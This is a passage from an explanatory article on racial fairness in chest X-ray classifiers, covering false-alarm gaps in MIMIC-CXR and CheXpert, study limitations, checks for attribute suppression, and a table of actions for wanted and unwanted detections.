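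Within MIMIC-CXR and within CheXpert, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But 107 of the 117 had a significant difference in false alarms in MIMIC-CXR, and 54 did in CheXpert. The typical gap between the groups with the most and fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 healthy X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. ("Healthy" here means without the finding in question.)

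Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the classifiers typically raised false alarms for 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and detected 50% of the findings. For White patients, the figures were 28% and 70%, so neither group was better served on both measures.

When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from all the hospitals, AUC did differ significantly by race for 40 of the 117 classifiers. Most of the Black patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so differences between hospitals could look like differences between races. The pattern within hospitals was similar for encoders pretrained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and even for an encoder with random weights. Balancing the encoder's training data by race is therefore unlikely to fix this problem.

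The study doesn't show that the groups' AUCs are equal. In MIMIC-CXR, the typical difference was 0.060, but a difference typically had to reach about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for the number of classifiers, so a moderate difference in ranking could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also used only simple classifiers on frozen encoders and didn't test whether changing the thresholds would help.

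Still, some of the fairness gaps that Yang and colleagues saw appear at new hospitals may come from shifted scores rather than worse ranking, because the gaps are differences in error rates at a shared threshold. A hospital can check this before it pays for retraining. Separate thresholds by race would require the system to use each patient's race, which may be unlawful or unacceptable to patients. However, Lotter reduced a similar bias with separate thresholds for each X-ray view.

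### Checking that suppression worked

An attribute may remain in a representation after one probe stops finding it, and a smaller fairness gap may have come at the patients' expense. These checks cover both possibilities:

1. Train new probes on the altered system, including one more powerful than a linear probe, since such a probe could still read sex after Askari and Golnari's erasure.
2. Train and test these probes at each hospital, so that a probe that transfers badly doesn't look like successful removal.
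3. Repeat the intervention test on the altered system, with an unrelated change of the same size as a control.
4. Compare false alarms and missed disease in each group at the threshold the hospital will actually use.
5. Treat all of a patient's images as one unit in the statistics. When Lotfinia and colleagues reassigned race among patients at random, a test that counted every image separately found a "significant" difference in false alarms 52% of the time. A test that kept each patient's images together did so 5% of the time.
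6. Compare each group's results with those from the original system. If it detected disease in 90% of one group and 80% of the other, and the new system detects 80% in both, the gap has gone but nobody is better off.

### Choosing an action

In the table below, "stable" means that the detection still works at sites that supplied no training data and passes the artefact controls. The ECG networks come closest to the fifth row, because they have worked in several settings even though nobody can fully explain them.

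| Present | Encoded | Used | Explained | Stable across sites | Action for a wanted detection | Action for an unwanted detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | – | – | Add a sensor that records it | None, but check routes around the sensor, such as file names |
| Yes | Not found | Not found | – | – | Train a system to detect it | Keep the system, and test again after every update |
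| Yes | Yes | No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Train a classifier on the representation and validate it as a new system | Leave the answers alone and restrict access to the representation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Don't rely on it | Look for a shortcut, balance the data and retrain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rely on it where a safe second test can confirm each alarm | Check the thresholds first, then try removing the information and measure the cost |
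| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Use it only at sites where it has passed a local test | Remove the cause, such as a hospital marker, or set thresholds for each site |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rely on it for the tested purpose and keep monitoring it | Remove it if it has no causal link to the disease, and otherwise limit its influence to that link |
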